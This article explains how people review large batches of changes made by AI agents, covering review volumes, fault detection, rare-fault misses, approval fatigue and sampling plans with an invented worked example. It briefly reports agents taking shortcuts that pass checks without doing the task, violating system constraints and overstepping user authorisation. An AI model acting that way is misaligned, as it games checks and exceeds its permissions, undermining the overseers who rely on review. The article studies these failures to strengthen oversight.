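# Human review of large-scale changes made by autonomous agents with data access

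## What these agents change and what a reviewer must decide

In human review of agent-made changes, people examine what an autonomous AI system has altered in an organisation's software or data, then keep, correct or undo those changes. It grew out of code review, in which one programmer reads another's work before it joins the shared program. The practice relies on a colleague being able to read roughly as fast as a colleague can write. This no longer holds with AI agents, because one person can have dozens of them working at once, leaving reviewers with more changes than they could open in a working week, let alone understand.

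An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools (such as a file editor, a terminal or a database connection) to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A reviewer is therefore often reviewing choices that no person made.

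*Write access* is permission to change code, settings or stored records, not only to read them. Agents with write access change four kinds of things.

Changes to code are the best documented. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Settings are values that control how a program behaves without altering its code. A common kind is the feature flag, which turns some behaviour on for certain users and off for the rest. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August 2026 to speed up the claude.ai website, with Claude writing the fixes. Anthropic's engineers added nearly 200 flags during the effort and removed more than half of them before it ended.

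Stored records are the data a business relies on, such as customer addresses, invoices and stock counts. Release notes reprinted in Releasebot's *Anthropic Updates & Release Notes* describe an agent for small firms that reconciles the books against payment settlements and prepares payroll. The owner approves the work before anything "sends, posts, or pays". Permissions determine who may read or alter what. An agent that gives a reporting tool access to the payroll table changes no salaries or code, but granting that access may be more serious than changing either.

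Code is much easier to review than office files or databases. Nearly every software team uses version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file and records who changed it. Google's book on software engineering calls it perhaps the most universally adopted tool in the industry. Athena Intelligence's *Knowledge workers don't have GitHub* (2026) describes how office files often lack any record of what changed or who changed it, and any way to restore an earlier version. Athena sells a product to fill that gap and so has a reason to overstate it, but the problem will be familiar to anyone who has had to work out which of several spreadsheets is current. Databases fall somewhere in between, depending on what logs and backups the owner keeps. A reviewer of changes to records may have to build tools that code reviewers already have.

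### The terms

A *change* is one unit of altered code, settings or data that a reviewer can accept or reject on its own, such as a correction to one customer's postcode. The size of the unit is a design choice. Scion, the system that Anthropic built in 2026 to store its code, uses a unit called a changeset, which lists the altered files and points to their new contents. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) explains that a changeset holds only what changed, so Scion needs further data structures even to show who last edited a file.

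A *diff* shows what a change added, removed or altered, such as an old postcode crossed out with the new one beside it. It is compact because it leaves out nearly everything else. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a post about the company's automated reviewer, describes the tool finding an old bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation. The bug was next to the code under review, where a person scanning the diff would have had no particular reason to look.

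A *pull request* is a proposed code change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared version, such as a twenty-line fix to a login page awaiting a colleague's approval. A *batch* is a set of changes made under one instruction or in one period and reviewed together, such as all the postcodes an agent corrected on Tuesday. The claude.ai effort was a batch of more than 3,000 merged changes, and people approved all of them, according to Help Net Security, but the number of approvals doesn't measure how much anyone read. To *revert* a change is to undo it after it has taken effect, as when a clerk restores an old postcode after a parcel comes back.

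A *fault* is a change that a fully informed reviewer would have rejected. Putting the new postcode on the record of another customer with the same name is a fault. Anthropic describes another from its own work, a change that would have broken authentication for a service and was easy to miss in the diff. An automated reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. It would still have been a fault if the engineer had approved it, which is why the definition refers to a fully informed reviewer rather than the actual one. The *fault rate* of a batch is the share of its changes that are faults.

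A *shortcut* is a way of passing the check on a task without doing what the task was for. For example, an agent told to clear a list of invoices that do not match their payments might post a balancing entry against each one. The list would then be empty and the automatic check would pass, but the invoices would still be wrong. Shortcuts are harder to catch than most faults because the change already passes the check that was supposed to expose it. Anthropic's engineers saw similar behavior while building Scion. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, they report that agents would sometimes violate core constraints of the system to satisfy a pattern that nobody should have allowed. Mynavi News also mentions two more ordinary failings, excessive validation and brute-force solutions where a suitable tool already existed.

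### How many changes there are

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, an engineering post published in October 2026, reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main code repository in May of that year and more than 30,000 a day in September. Qing Wang, Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt repeat these figures in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people.

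These are the company's own counts, which mix tiny changes with large ones and include any that people still wrote by hand. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it both makes the agent and uses it very heavily. But the growth extends beyond Anthropic. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, recorded 1 billion commits (saved sets of edits) in 2025 and 275 million a week by April 2026, according to its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about fourteen times the 2025 weekly average, counting people's and agents' commits together.

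Honeycomb, a smaller firm that sells tools for monitoring software, reports a more modest and perhaps more typical increase, from about 30 pull requests on a peak weekday to about 70. It notes that its average day sees roughly half the peak. Honeycomb could not tell how much of the increase came from AI. One of its heaviest users of Claude Code ran 22 sessions in a month, but the version history showed no trace of AI authorship because a setting had switched the label off. A team that plans to read agents' changes more closely than people's has to be able to tell them apart, and the version history would not have identified this user's AI-written changes.

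### Three decisions

A reviewer who opens a diff may be trying to decide about the change, the batch it came in, or the agent, though people tend to speak of review as one activity with one purpose.

*Accepting a change* means deciding whether to keep it or reject it. The reviewer needs the diff, the purpose of the change, and enough knowledge of the surrounding system to see what it might break. How much of each is a matter of policy. According to the account quoted by Second Thoughts, the seven engineers who built Scion still review every change request, but they examine its intent and no longer read every line. A reviewer who reads for intent will notice when a change should not exist at all, and the Scion engineers found that their role was very often to say "no" to Claude. But that reviewer will probably approve a good plan with one wrong line in it, and must rely on tests to find the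 line.

*Judging a batch* means deciding whether to let it stand, hold it back or revert all of it. Individual changes now matter mainly as evidence about the batch. Suppose an agent corrects 5,000 addresses and a reviewer finds 6 wrong ones in a random sample of 200. That 3 percent error rate suggests about 150 wrong addresses in all, so fixing only the six would leave most of the errors in place. This estimate depends on the sample being random. If the reviewer had picked the 200 most suspicious addresses, the six errors would reveal very little about the other 4,800. Reviewers can also judge a batch by its results, without relying on how carefully anyone read the diffs. The claude.ai team says that none of its 3,000-odd changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback, and that the product became about three times faster.

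*Deciding how far to trust an agent* concerns changes it has not made yet. The options are to widen or narrow its write access, drop human approval for some type of change, or keep the current arrangement. In Anthropic's own repositories, code owners may decide which low-risk changes can merge on automated checks alone, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a detailed Japanese summary of the post by Wang and her co-authors. Such a decision is a forecast, and it may fail if next month's tasks are unlike last month's, even if the measurements behind it were accurate.

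Reviewers have to divide their hours among the three decisions. To stop damaging changes, a reviewer should read the changes most likely to do damage. To estimate the fault rate, the reviewer needs a random sample, most of which will be dull and correct. To see whether an agent is getting better or worse, someone has to take comparable samples every month, even when nothing seems wrong.

### Review as a way of knowing the system

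Reviewers also learn from what they read. Wang and her co-authors say code review serves both to find problems before release and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. That shared understanding has no obvious place in a calculation of faults caught per hour, and a team that cuts back on review can easily lose it without noticing.

No member of the Claude Code team holds a complete mental model of the product, and the team thinks nobody needs one. When people want to understand part of the code, they ask Claude for an explanation, which takes a few minutes and, according to the team's claim as reported by @IT, reflects the current code. The team's view has some merit, because human memory of a codebase goes stale quickly when thousands of changes arrive, and few people on a large project ever knew all of it. But the view is contested, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody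 Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes practitioners as testing it.

An explanation on demand helps a person who already knows what to ask. The reviewer of a proposed deletion has to suspect that some forgotten monthly report still uses the table, and that suspicion comes from experience with the system. An explanation from the same model that wrote the change may also repeat the misunderstanding behind it. Neither point proves that the team is wrong about its own product, but they suggest that cutting reading time eventually makes people worse at judging the few changes they still see.

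### An invented example

The trade-offs are easier to follow with numbers, so the following company will serve as a running example. The company and all its figures are invented.

An agent maintains the company's customer and billing system and makes 10,000 changes a week. Most correct single records. Some alter code or business rules, such as the rule that sets a discount. A few are deletions or changes to permissions or the database schema (the layout of its tables and columns). The loss from a fault is measured in arbitrary units, where one wrong record is a loss of 1.

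| Kind of change | Changes a week | Fault rate | Loss per fault | Expected faults | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record corrections | 9,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Code and rules | 900 | 2% | 10 | 18 | 180 |
| Deletions, schema, permissions | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.37% | | 37 | 10,189 |

The last two columns are averages over many weeks and assume that nobody reviews anything. The reviewers have 50 hours a week between them. At ten minutes per change, that is enough to read 300 changes, or 3 percent of the total. Reading all of them would take about 1,667 hours.

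The example is easier than a real review in at least two ways. Nobody in a real company knows the fault rates in advance, and a schema change takes far longer to understand than a postcode. Even so, the example leaves three design questions open.

The 100 deletions, schema changes and permission changes carry about 98 percent of the expected loss, and 300 readings would cover each of them three times. But the case for reading only these changes depends on fault rates that somebody has to estimate, partly by reading routine changes that would do little harm if faulty. It also assumes that a reviewer who reads a faulty deletion will recognise it as faulty.

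A reviewer must decide whether to read individual changes or measure their combined effect. If an agent lowers 9,000 customers' credit limits by 1 percent each, a reviewer might approve every diff without noticing that the company's total lending has dropped. Checking the total would reveal the drop, but it can miss a single harmful change, such as giving the wrong person access to the payroll.

Reviewers must also decide how long to keep reviewing. If the agent made nine faulty record corrections every week, reviewers who spent all 300 readings on randomly chosen corrections and never missed a fault would still find nothing wrong in about three weeks out of four.

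## How much a human reviewer catches

The invented company's reviewers could read all 100 deletions, schema changes and permission changes that the agent makes in a week and still let harmful ones through. About ten of the 100 are faulty. *Detection probability* is the chance that a reviewer who reads a faulty change recognises the fault. If it is 60 percent (an invented figure, like the others), reviewers who read all 100 changes once would catch about six faulty ones and miss about four, leaving an expected loss of 4,000 units.

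An approved change is less likely to be faulty than an unread one, but it can still be faulty. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and the reviewer passes every sound change and 40 percent of the faulty ones, 94 changes pass and four of those are faulty. Review has then lowered the fault rate from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent. Missed faults also make estimates of the total too low. In the earlier example of 5,000 corrected addresses, six errors in a random sample of 200 suggested about 150 errors in all. If the reviewer recognises only 60 percent of wrong addresses, the sample probably contained ten, which puts the total nearer 250.

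Reviewers miss faults they have looked at because many faults look like correct work. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* gives the example of a missing permission check on a path through the code that no test takes. The code compiles and passes every test despite the fault. GitHub advises reviewers to trace the most critical path in the diff from input to output, and its ten-minute review schedule allots three minutes to this. Much of the remaining code gets a scan at most, so a fault there is more likely to be missed, even though the approval covers the whole change.

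### Size, speed and fatigue

The main figures on how review weakens with size and speed come from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006, when people still wrote all the code. SmartBear Software ran the study and sold the review tool the developers used. According to SmartBear's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that this was production code. The developers worked in San Jose, Boulder, Hyderabad and Budapest.

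The number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and SmartBear set an absolute maximum of 400 lines per review. It also advised against reading faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. According to a reader's summary of the full study at mikeconley.ca, 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average. The evidence on fatigue is weaker. SmartBear got its one-hour limit partly by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, and cited other research for the claim that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

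None of this gives a detection probability, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may find few defects per line in a 1,000-line change because they got tired, or because most of the code was repetitive and had few defects. They also chose their own pace and may have sped through the easy parts. Cisco's developers can't have kept to the limits, since the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each. A few enormous reviews could account for much of that average.

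The limits are still a useful check on a reviewer's workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median AI-authored pull request at one company changed 66 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing a change that size takes about ten minutes, which is what the invented company allows. A reviewer who spends the same ten minutes on a 400-line change is reading 2,400 lines an hour. Line counts are no guide to the work of reviewing stored records, because checking a one-line postcode correction may mean finding the customer's letter.

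### When faults are rare

Careful reviewers may also miss faults because they seldom see any. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-rayed bag. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments by Jeremy Wolfe's group and others in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised misses from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent, sometimes higher. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices.

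Signal detection theory, the standard account of such tasks, separates *sensitivity* (how well a person can tell targets from other things) from the *criterion* (how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target). Suppose the evidence from harmless bags and from dangerous bags forms two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 2.56 standard deviations apart. A criterion halfway between them gives 10 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms. Moving it 0.76 standard deviations towards the dangerous bags raises misses to 30 percent and cuts false alarms to about 2 percent, with no change in sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues report that shifts of this kind account for most of the effect in the literature. Searchers may also give up sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting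 attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials.

In the invented company, faults occur in 10 percent of the deletions, schema changes and permission changes, 2 percent of the code changes and 0.1 percent of the record corrections. The rate for record corrections is below the 1 to 30 percent range that Caruso and colleagues used to define low prevalence. It is closer to the rate in breast screening, which is three or four cancers per 1,000 women according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

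It is unclear how far the effect carries over to diffs. Searchers in the laboratory spend seconds on a picture and know what the target looks like, while code reviewers spend minutes reasoning about what a program will do, can run it, and often don't know in advance what kind of fault to look for. But a diff, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reader moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of watchkeeping.

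In several recent experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, so they might be less prone to this effect. But months in which nothing breaks may gradually make them more reluctant too, which these experiments don't test.

Most attempted remedies have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. In that study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in blocks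 of 250 displays, a tenth of which held a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered through the block, improved detection of the rare targets without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had appeared among the added displays. Planting wrong postcodes among the record corrections would therefore probably do little to help a reviewer notice missing permission checks.

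Planting faults also measures directly how likely a reviewer is to catch one. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 39 to 78 percent. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove all of them before the changes take effect.

### Trusting the machine, or saying one doesn't

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people trusted automation beyond its capability, and also left it unused when it could have helped. In a second paper, He and colleagues draw on the same literature to warn that over-reliance grows when operators cannot keep up with what they supervise. Neither paper measures the bias in people reading diffs, so neither provides an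 effect size to use in a calculation.

The bias could do harm when a reviewer reads an agent's description of its own change, because the reviewer may check that the code matches the description and never ask whether the change should exist. SmartBear had the same worry about human authors. In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes had made the reviewers less careful. SmartBear read a random 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes, because the reviewers disputed the notes and looked well beyond them. But that benefit came from people rereading their own work, and a fluent description from an agent doesn't prove that anything has reread the code.

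Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78 percent of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They asked respondents how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation once the automatic tests had passed. For a refactor, which reorganises code and should not change its behaviour, 52.3 percent were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7 percent an AI's. This was the largest gap among the eight. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation.

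The same survey covered what makes a change reviewable, meaning that it comes with enough context and evidence to be worth reviewing. Before starting on an AI-authored change, 66.5 percent of respondents wanted passing tests, 56.9 percent a clear description or intent, and 41.8 percent evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Respondents put off reviewing changes with vague descriptions (64.9 percent), very large undivided changes (51.0 percent) and changes that altered behaviour without tests (51.0 percent). Several of these conditions should help reviewers catch problems, since a reviewer who knows what a change is for can recognise when it does something else. However, the survey relied on what people said they do and did not measure whether they catch more problems under these conditions.

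### What happens when the volume rises

He and colleagues examined records of what reviewers did with 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

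The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Machine reviewers did much of the reviewing that people no longer did. The study covers one company, which He and colleagues regard as a near-ideal setting for AI adoption. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports the same study, with matching universities, month and percentages.

Human reviews with a written comment also fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at about 50 percent. People still reviewed more pull requests in total than before. If the 89 percent share also held in early 2025, people then reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests and skipped 11. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them and skipped 99.

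Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-authored pull requests more than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the mandate, they also drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merge.

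The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly over the period. The study presents this only as some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, so a company that became worse at noticing faults could have a low revert rate for that reason. An approval without comments also doesn't prove that the reviewer read nothing. The study measured coverage and comments, but the probability that a reviewer detects a fault remains unknown.

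Longer discussion is just as hard to interpret. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a human reviewer opened averaged 1.76 rounds on human-written code and ran 11.8 percent longer on AI-written code. This comparison covers 116,874 conversations about human-written code and 6,519 about AI-written code, and part of the extra length comes from agents' replies. In one 16-turn exchange, the agent offered to open a separate pull request and then replied that it couldn't. Questions about what the code was for or why it was there made up 17 percent of reviewers' comments on AI-written code, compared with 31 percent on human-written code. The dataset excludes changes that were approved without a comment on a particular line.

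In public projects, review coverage is often much lower. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests and found that 61.4 percent had no recorded review and only 15.9 percent showed any human participation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests for code that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment. The people who wrote this code may have checked it themselves without leaving a record.

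*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points in human review between AI and other pull requests. AI authorship may not be the cause, because the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produce most of it.

### Approval fatigue

Some agents ask permission before each risky step, so a person may face dozens of small decisions in an afternoon. People may then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 percent of permission prompts. The post introduces a feature that replaces most of those prompts, so Anthropic has an interest in showing that the prompts work badly.

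The 93 percent acceptance rate isn't enough to show that users are inattentive. Two users could each accept 93 percent of 1,000 prompts, ten of which are for harmful actions. One reads every prompt and refuses all ten, along with 60 harmless requests that weren't wanted. The other refuses 70 at random without reading any, and on average stops fewer than one of the ten harmful actions.

Most requests may well be harmless. Anthropic assembled only 52 real examples of its agent overstepping what a user had authorised, and it explains that for each one, Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to capture it. That count isn't a measured rate, but it is consistent with harmful requests being rare. To tell the two users apart, an organisation would need to know what each did with the ten harmful requests. Time spent per prompt would be a weaker clue, since an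 experienced user can refuse a bad command at a glance.

### Whether a second reader helps

Having two people read each change catches more faults, but the gain is smaller when they tend to miss the same ones. If each reader catches 60 percent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so together they catch 84 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, because a fault that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for the next. Suppose each reader catches 90 percent of easy faults and 30 percent of hard ones, and half the faults are of each kind. Each reader still catches 60 percent overall, but two readers together catch 99 percent of the easy faults and only 51 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 75 percent.

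| Readers | All faults equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |

This calculation is still optimistic because it assumes that readers miss faults independently of each other. If 40 percent of the faults can't be seen in the diff and are apparent only to someone who knows about a forgotten monthly report, readers without that knowledge will catch at most 60 percent, however many of them there are.

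The search experiments don't settle whether a second reviewer helps. Wolfe's group tried having two searchers work together, and it was one of the remedies that failed. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive, since one study found that it reduced the effect of rarity and another found that it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than using two screeners, which is mildly encouraging evidence for using a second reader.

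A company that has two people review the same change should try to keep them from missing the same errors. It could pair someone who knows the billing rules with someone who knows the code, and keep each from seeing the other's verdict. One might also work from the original request without the agent's description. All of this takes hours that reviewers could spend on changes nobody has read, and reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied were already falling behind.

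Two separate readings allow a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, but correlated misses also make this estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 faults, half easy and half hard as before, and each reader finds 60, with 45 of them found by both. The second reader found 45 of the first reader's 60, which suggests a detection probability of 75 percent and a total of 80 faults. Together the readers found 75, so they would conclude that five remain, when there are 25.

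## Dividing reading time across a large batch

The hypothetical company's reviewers have time to read 300 of the week's 10,000 changes, and which 300 they should choose depends on their goal. To estimate how many mistakes the agent makes, they need a sample that represents the whole batch, which will consist mostly of routine, correct postcode changes. To prevent damage, they should first read the high-loss changes, meaning deletions, schema changes and permission changes.

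Auditors face the same choice, since nobody can check every invoice at a large company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* lets an auditor examine every item, pick items that look suspicious or involve large sums, or draw a sample. An auditor who hand-picks items cannot project the results onto the rest.

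### Measuring the fault rate

In a simple random sample, every change has the same chance of selection. If reviewers read 300 randomly selected changes and find no faults, their best estimate of the fault rate is zero, but they should not conclude that the whole batch is free of faults.

The *rule of three* gives a more useful answer. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications.

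The rule follows from the chance that *n* random changes are all sound, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the fault rate is *p*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 readings the limit is 1 percent, because a batch with a higher fault rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20.

This assumes that readers recognise every fault they read. If they catch 60 percent, they see faults at a rate of 0.6*p*. A clean sample then puts 0.6*p* below 1 percent, so *p* is below about 1.7 percent, or up to 167 faults in the batch. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, warns that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document he examines. It adds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, which looks optimistic given the miss rates in the search experiments.

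The invented company's overall fault rate is 0.37 percent, so reviewers who read 300 random changes a week and detect 60 percent of the faults in them would find no faults in about half of all weeks. The agent still makes about 37 faults in such a week, with an expected loss of over 10,000 units.

According to the same standard, batch size has virtually no effect on the sample an auditor needs unless the batch is very small. So 300 clean readings give the same 1 percent upper limit on the fault rate for 10,000 changes as for a million, although 1 percent of a million is 10,000 faults. But batch size matters a great deal to an auditor looking for one particular bad change. A sample of 300 from 10,000 has a 3 percent chance of including that change, so a reader who detects 60 percent of faults has a 1.8 percent chance of catching it. For a 95 percent chance of even including it, the auditor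 would have to read 9,500 changes.

A sample of the agent's changes also can't show what the agent failed to change. Similarly, the PCAOB says that an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to start from a source other than the accounts, such as shipping documents. The company could sample customers' letters and check that each one led to a correction.

### Sampling each kind of change separately

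A simple random sample of 300 would contain, on average, 270 record corrections, 27 code changes and 3 high-loss changes. Reviewers can learn very little from three changes about a group in which one in ten is faulty. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the batch into groups and drawing a random sample from each, so reviewers can choose how many changes to read from each group.

The usual way to divide readings among groups is *Neyman allocation*, which makes the number of readings from each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. The name comes from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, but Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, reports that others had traced the idea back to 1883. When each change is either faulty or sound, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion of faulty changes. It is largest when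 half the changes are faulty and close to zero when nearly all are sound, because another reading from such a group will probably give the same result as the last one.

| Kind of change | Changes | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record corrections | 9,000 | 0.032 | 284 | 194 |
| Code and rules | 900 | 0.140 | 126 | 86 |
| Deletions, schema, permissions | 100 | 0.300 | 30 | 20 |
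| All | 10,000 | | 440 | 300 |

The record corrections get 284/440 of the 300 readings, or about 194. The last column is rounded because the formula rarely gives whole numbers, as Wright (2016) notes in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*.

The benefit is a more precise estimate. If readers recognise every fault, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 35 faults for a simple random sample and 25 for this one. A simple random sample would need about 570 readings to match that precision. But an error of 25 is still large when the true number is 37, and a week's reading gives only a rough idea of the fault rate however the company divides it.

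The formula requires fault rates that the company doesn't know yet, but Kadane points out that small departures from the best allocation do little harm. If the company guessed the rates wrongly and read 150, 120 and 30 changes from the three groups, the standard error would rise only from about 25 faults to about 26.

When reading times differ between groups, the formula divides each group's share by the square root of its time per reading, so a group that takes four times as long gets half the weight. Reading times are also uncertain. Kadane faced this problem while planning an audit of a government database. He could guess which records would take longer to check, but his estimate of the total time could have been wrong by a factor of five. He therefore listed the records to check in a fixed order, starting with one from each group and then repeatedly adding one from the group where another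 reading would reduce the variance most for the time it takes. Wherever the auditors run out of time, no other division of the same time would have given a more precise estimate.

Reviewers who can't predict how long a diff will take could work through such a list, but they would have to stop for reasons unrelated to what they find. A reviewer who quits early after a run of clean changes, or who looks ahead and stops before a change that looks troublesome, biases the sample.

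### Catching harmful changes

A reviewer who wants to prevent damage should rank changes by the expected loss that each minute of reading averts:

fault probability × loss if faulty × detection probability ÷ reading time

Most of this formula comes from search theory. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes, who may look in the right box and still miss it. The searcher scores each box by multiplying the probability that it holds the object by the chance of detecting it there, then dividing by the time the search takes. Always searching the highest-scoring box next minimizes the average time to find the object. Lidbetter credits this solution to David Blackwell and, independently, to Black. The score leaves out loss because the searcher only wants to find one object quickly. A batch can contain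 many faults, some far worse than others, so reviewers must also multiply by each fault's loss. Kadane gives a matching result for when total effort is fixed, showing that taking items in order of benefit per unit of effort yields the greatest total benefit.

At the invented company every reading takes ten minutes, so reading time doesn't affect the order.

| Kind of change | Loss averted per reading | Readings | Loss averted |
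|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, schema, permissions | 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Code and rules | 0.02 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 200 | 24 |
| Record corrections | 0.001 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.0006 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 300 | 6,024 |

Reading all 100 high-loss changes and 200 of the 900 code changes averts about 6,024 of the 10,189 units of expected loss. This assumes that reviewers stop or reverse each fault they catch before it does harm. Reading 300 changes at random covers 3 percent of every group and averts 0.03 × 0.6 × 10,189, or about 183 units. The Neyman allocation averts about 1,210 units, nearly all of it from reading 20 high-loss changes.

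The order stays the same even if the inputs are far off. If only 1 percent of the high-loss changes were faulty instead of 10 percent, reading one would still avert 6 units, 50 times as much as reading a code change. Similarly, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could alone contain more error than they are willing to tolerate.

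The 200 code readings add very little, and the company might do better to read the high-loss changes again. In Lidbetter's formula, each failed search multiplies the value of searching the same box again by the chance of a miss. A second reading of a high-loss change is therefore worth 0.4 × 60, or 24 units. A third is worth 9.6 units, which is still 80 times as much as the first reading of a code change. Reading each high-loss change three times would avert 9,360 units if readers' misses were independent. If half the faults are easy to see and half are hard, as in the earlier example, the figure is about 8,300. If every reader misses the same faults, it stays at 6,000.

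Reading code would be the better use of time only if that last possibility were almost exactly true, because a second reader needs only a 0.3 percent chance of catching a fault that the first one missed for a second opinion to be worth more. On these figures, the company should spend most of its spare readings on second opinions, but it may have too few people who know the schema well enough. The conclusion also depends on the invented loss of 1,000 units per fault, and a real company may have no good way of estimating that number.

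If the company does read 200 code changes, it should pick them at random unless it has a good reason to suspect particular ones. Reviewers can then use what they find to estimate how common faults are in the whole group. Picking individual changes by a risk score like Meta's might catch more faults, but the results would no longer support an estimate for the unread code.

### Keeping a random reserve

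Under the ranked plan, reviewers never read a record correction. If an update to the agent raised the fault rate in that group from 0.1 to 5 percent, weekly faults would rise from 9 to 450 and the reviewers would see none of them. They also could not find out that their original figure of 0.1 percent was wrong.

*ISA 330*, an international auditing standard, guards against this kind of blind spot by requiring auditors to check every material class of transactions directly, however low they have assessed its risk. It also suggests making the choice of checks somewhat unpredictable.

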